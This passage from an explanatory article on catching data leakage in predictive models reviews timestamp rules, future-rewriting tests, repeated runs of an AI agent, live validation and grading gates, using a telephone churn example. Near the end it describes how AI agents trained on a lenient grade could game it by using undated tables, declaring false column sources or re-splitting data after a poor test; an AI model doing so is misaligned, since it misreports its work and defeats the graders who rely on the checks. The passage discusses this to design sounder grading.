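LEAP is only as reliable as the timestamps in the data. The Open University data record when a student submitted an assignment but not when the grade came back. Under LEAP, analysts drop such a field unless they state an assumption about it, and the researchers assumed that each score was visible as soon as the student submitted the assignment. By week eight, the average score was the most important input in the best model, so the later results depend on that assumption. The first-week results probably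 depend on it much less, because few students have submitted anything by then.

The procedure also doesn't check the evaluation split. The researchers split the cases at random, which mixes different runs of a course and may put a student who took two courses on both sides of the split. They leave more realistic splits to future work.

Applying the date cutoff to the sources before joining them prevents the fan-out in the telephone example, but only because the extra tickets came from June. If some customers had opened three tickets in May, all three tickets would pass the date check, and each of those customers would still appear three times. Catching these duplicates requires counting rows before and after the join.

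### Rewriting the future

A date check tests whether the code reads late records. Another approach is to change the late records and see whether anything moves. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, describes a system that looks for money laundering in instant euro payments and has to decide on each payment within 200 milliseconds. It computes 29 inputs, such as counts of an account's earlier payments. For any input f, payment e at time t and stream of events E, it requires that

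f(e, E) = f(e, { e′ ∈ E : time of e′ < t }).

In words, deleting everything from time t onwards must not alter the value.

The system tests this on many randomly generated streams of payments. One test replaces all the events from a chosen moment onwards with different ones and checks that every value computed for an earlier time stays the same. This test can be written without knowing how a leak might arise, because a wrong date filter, join condition or sort order would all show up in the same way. A second test computes each input twice, once with the database query used for training and once with the program that scores live payments, and checks that the two values match.

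Together, the tests found three defects in code that had already passed human review.

1. An account's first payment received a count of 1 earlier payment instead of 0.
2. The system confused an account's outgoing payments with its incoming ones, because it stored both under the same key.
3. A count of earlier payments included some made in the same millisecond.

The first defect is easy to reproduce in the telephone company's data:

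```sql
SELECT c.customer_id,
       COUNT(*)           AS n_rows,     -- 1 if there are no tickets
       COUNT(t.ticket_id) AS n_tickets   -- 0 if there are no tickets
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN tickets t
  ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
 AND t.opened < DATE '2026-06-01'
GROUP BY c.customer_id;
```

A `LEFT JOIN` keeps customers who have no tickets by giving each of them one row with empty ticket columns. `COUNT(*)` counts that row, so a customer with no tickets gets the same count as a customer with one, even though the code looks correct. `COUNT(t.ticket_id)` skips the row because its ticket ID is empty.

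Abolfadl writes that all three defects would have inflated the reported performance, but didn't measure this, and it seems doubtful for the first. An extra count of 1 blurs the difference between a new account and one with a single earlier payment. If anything, this should make prediction harder, since the model gave its highest scores mostly to payments to new recipients. The extra count also contains nothing from the future, so rewriting future events wouldn't have exposed it, and the comparison between the two programs must have found it. The same is probably true of the mixed-up payments. Only the third defect clearly breaks the timing rule.

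The two tests cover different errors, and both have gaps. If the definition of an input is wrong, both programs will compute the same wrong value. The first test rewrites only data with future timestamps. The retention team overwrites the retention-call flag, a field in the customer table, during June. Unless the company also logs each change as a dated event, the test would not change the flag and would pass.

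### Repeating the analysis under small changes

The checks so far examine data or code. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, instead examine how an AI agent's conclusion varies when the agent repeats the analysis. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lower student-teacher ratio goes with better school results. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

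For each dataset, the agent analyzed the real data 100 times, all with small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. In some runs, the researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones or shuffled the names. In others, they told the agent beforehand that the answer was surely yes, or surely no. The agent also did 100 analyses of data in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, so that no real relationship remained.

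The results go through two checks. The "Yes check" asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data by the area that their two distributions share,

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx.

An OVL of 0 means that the agent answers quite differently when the data contain a signal than when they don't, and 1 means that it answers the same way in both cases. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

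Five datasets passed both checks. For the other six, Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was between 21 and 34, so it mostly said no even without the checks. The exception was the question about schools, with an average of 55.8 and an OVL of 0.28. The main lesson is that a single run can mislead, since every dataset had at least one run that gave a "yes". A second agent read each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a higher answer, but this was a poor substitute for repeated runs. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual frequency (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

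Rewolinski and colleagues describe stability as "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent can be consistently wrong. They didn't test leaked data, but the design makes it possible to work out what would happen. Suppose the question is whether the retention-call flag identifies customers who will leave. In the real table, 90.9% of flagged customers leave. Irrelevant columns don't change that, and a leading statement is unlikely to outweigh it. Generic column names would even hide the one clue that might make an agent suspicious. Shuffling the columns cuts the figure to about 10%, the overall churn rate. The agent should therefore say yes to the real data and no to the shuffled data, and the leak should pass both checks comfortably. (Shuffling the column names might confuse some runs, but that would affect a legitimate input just as much.)

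Running the agent on shuffled data tests whether it would report a signal when there is none. This check doesn't catch a leak, because a leak is a strong signal, though one that won't exist on the prediction date.

With the fan-out join, the agent fails the Overlap check when the question is whether churn exceeds 20.8%. Shuffling a column doesn't change its average, so the agent sees 25% in both versions. A correct average would fail in the same way, so the failure can't be used to tell whether the join is wrong.

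A more useful variant for detecting leakage would shuffle one column at a time. Rewolinski and colleagues let users define their own version of "no signal", so their method could do this. If the conclusion no longer holds when `retention_call` is shuffled, the analyst knows which column to investigate, but someone still has to find out when the company fills it in.

### Waiting for the real outcomes

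The most direct check is to use the model and see what happens. *How Braze Overcame Data Leakage to Build Predictive Churn* (Willet-Jeffries, 2020) describes doing this for a churn product at Braze, which sells marketing software. Braze's clients define churn their own way and expect a trained model immediately, so Braze can't choose a group of users in advance and follow them. It starts with users as they are now and works backwards through their event histories to reconstruct how they looked at an earlier date. Any field it fails to restore properly carries later information into the training data.

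Willet-Jeffries, who managed the engineering work, reports that such leaks could come from almost any stage of training and that unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, often missed them. Braze therefore added a validation stage. When a model scores a client's users, the software saves the scores of a random sample. After the prediction period, it checks which of those users left and compares the model's performance with its performance in the earlier test. The live scores can't contain leaked outcomes because the outcomes didn't exist when the model made them, so a large drop in performance is a warning sign.

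Most of Braze's models predict two weeks ahead, so every change to the code would take at least two weeks to check. To avoid the wait, Braze stored anonymised snapshots of user data from the training date and the later validation date. Whenever engineers change the code, the software automatically trains a model on the old snapshot and tests it against the later one, which takes minutes. Willet-Jeffries says that this greatly reduced the risk of leakage, but gives no figures for how many leaks it found or how far scores fell. Engineers also can't use a snapshot to test a data field that the company added after taking it.

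Live validation is less sensitive when the sample is small. If the telephone company followed 1,000 customers, of whom 100 left, an AUC of about 0.80 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.05. Many of the average effects in Roth's experiments, at 0.02 to 0.04, would be too small to detect. With all 10,000 customers, the margin would be about ±0.02.

Acting on the predictions can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose 30% of the selected customers would leave without an offer, and the company sends every selected customer an offer that one in five of those leavers accepts. Only 24% then leave. The company can avoid this problem by withholding the offer from a random group of selected customers, but at the figures used earlier, withholding it from 100 of them gives up about $2,200 in expected profit.

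Live validation tests the model that is actually running, so it can catch problems that no check on the training data would find. Abolfadl converted a trained model to a different file format and found that its scores changed by less than one ten-millionth on average. But the number of alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, because the alert threshold was so low that tiny rounding differences pushed payments across it.

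### Making the grade depend on the checks

A grader can combine these checks with a conclusion-consistency check by making the upstream checks a condition for any credit:

grade = V(R, C) × U,

where V is the consistency score from before, and U is 1 if the analysis passes every required upstream check and 0 otherwise. A well-argued conclusion then earns nothing if the data behind it fail. This resembles SCIRIGOR's weakest-link scoring, but it requires no reference analysis for each question. MLE-STAR's leakage checker is also a kind of gate, since it inspects the data preparation before a solution runs. Roth gives the reason for such a rule: no later step in a workflow can repair an error made at the split.

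The gate's value depends on which errors its checks can detect. The table applies each method to the four telephone analyses. The entries are deductions from how the methods work, not test results.

| Check | Retention-call flag | Fan-out join | Login gap measured on 30 June | Random split of monthly rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | No | No | No | No |
| Roth's software | No | No | No | Only if the analyst splits by customer |
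| Random split against a later test | No | No | No | Yes, if each month has its own outcome |
| LEAP | Yes, by excluding a field without a date | Yes, because the extra tickets date from June | Yes | No |
| Rewriting future events | Only if the company logs changes to the flag | Yes, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| Repeated runs with small changes | No | Not informative | No | No |
| Live outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

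The two tools that check only code catch almost nothing here, because all four analyses fit their models in an acceptable order and their faults lie in what the columns and rows mean. Code checks are still useful because they target other common mistakes, such as choosing a model by its test score. But a grader who added only a code check to the consistency score would still pass most or all of these four analyses.

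In the earlier example, 60 of 100 analyses are correct and the consistency check passes 90% of both the correct and the incorrect ones, so an analysis that passes still has a 60% chance of being correct. Suppose a gate of upstream checks stops half of the incorrect analyses and 5% of the correct ones, regardless of how the conclusions are written. About 51 correct and 18 incorrect analyses then pass both the gate and the consistency check, which raises the chance that a passing analysis is correct to 74%. The gate doesn't help with errors that the upstream checks can't detect.

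False alarms also accumulate. If five independent checks each reject 5% of correct analyses, together they reject about 23%. A grader can limit the damage by sending failed analyses to a person instead of scoring them zero, but reviewing them takes that person's time.

A missing check shouldn't count as a pass. If a table has no timestamps, LEAP's assertion has nothing to test, and a grade of "not verified" would be more accurate than 1 or 0. If missing checks counted as passes, agents trained on the grade would gain by working with undated tables. They could also learn to declare false sources for a column, or to split the data again after a poor final test. The grader should therefore run the checks itself and keep the timestamps and the final test data out of the agent's reach.

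The checks vary widely in the time, work and data they require. Counting rows before and after a join takes seconds, and Yang and colleagues designed their code analysis to be fast enough to run while an analyst works. LEAP requires dated records and excludes inputs whose dates are unclear. Abolfadl's tests require engineers to define every input in a special notation. The repeated runs took 200 full analyses per dataset. Most verdicts on the real data settled within five to ten runs, but the closest cases needed 50 to 100. Strict separation in time also reduces the data available. Abolfadl first planned to leave 30 days between the training and test periods, found that this would discard 79% of the usable data, and settled for one day.

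Checking against live outcomes catches the most errors and takes the longest, but benchmark designers don't have to wait because they work with past data. They can do what Braze did with its snapshots. They would give the agent the company's records as they stood on 1 June, ask for a program that scores customers, and run that program on the records as they stood on 1 July, with July's departures hidden. An analysis that reported an AUC of 0.82 but scored 0.50 on July would fail the gate. To allow for real changes between the months, the designers could also run a simple model they know is clean. If its score fell by 0.03 while the agent's fell by 0.32, a real change such as a competitor's price cut would be unlikely to explain the agent's drop.

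The designers would need the dated copies of the database that Elder recommends. With only the latest version, the retention-call flag would pass again.
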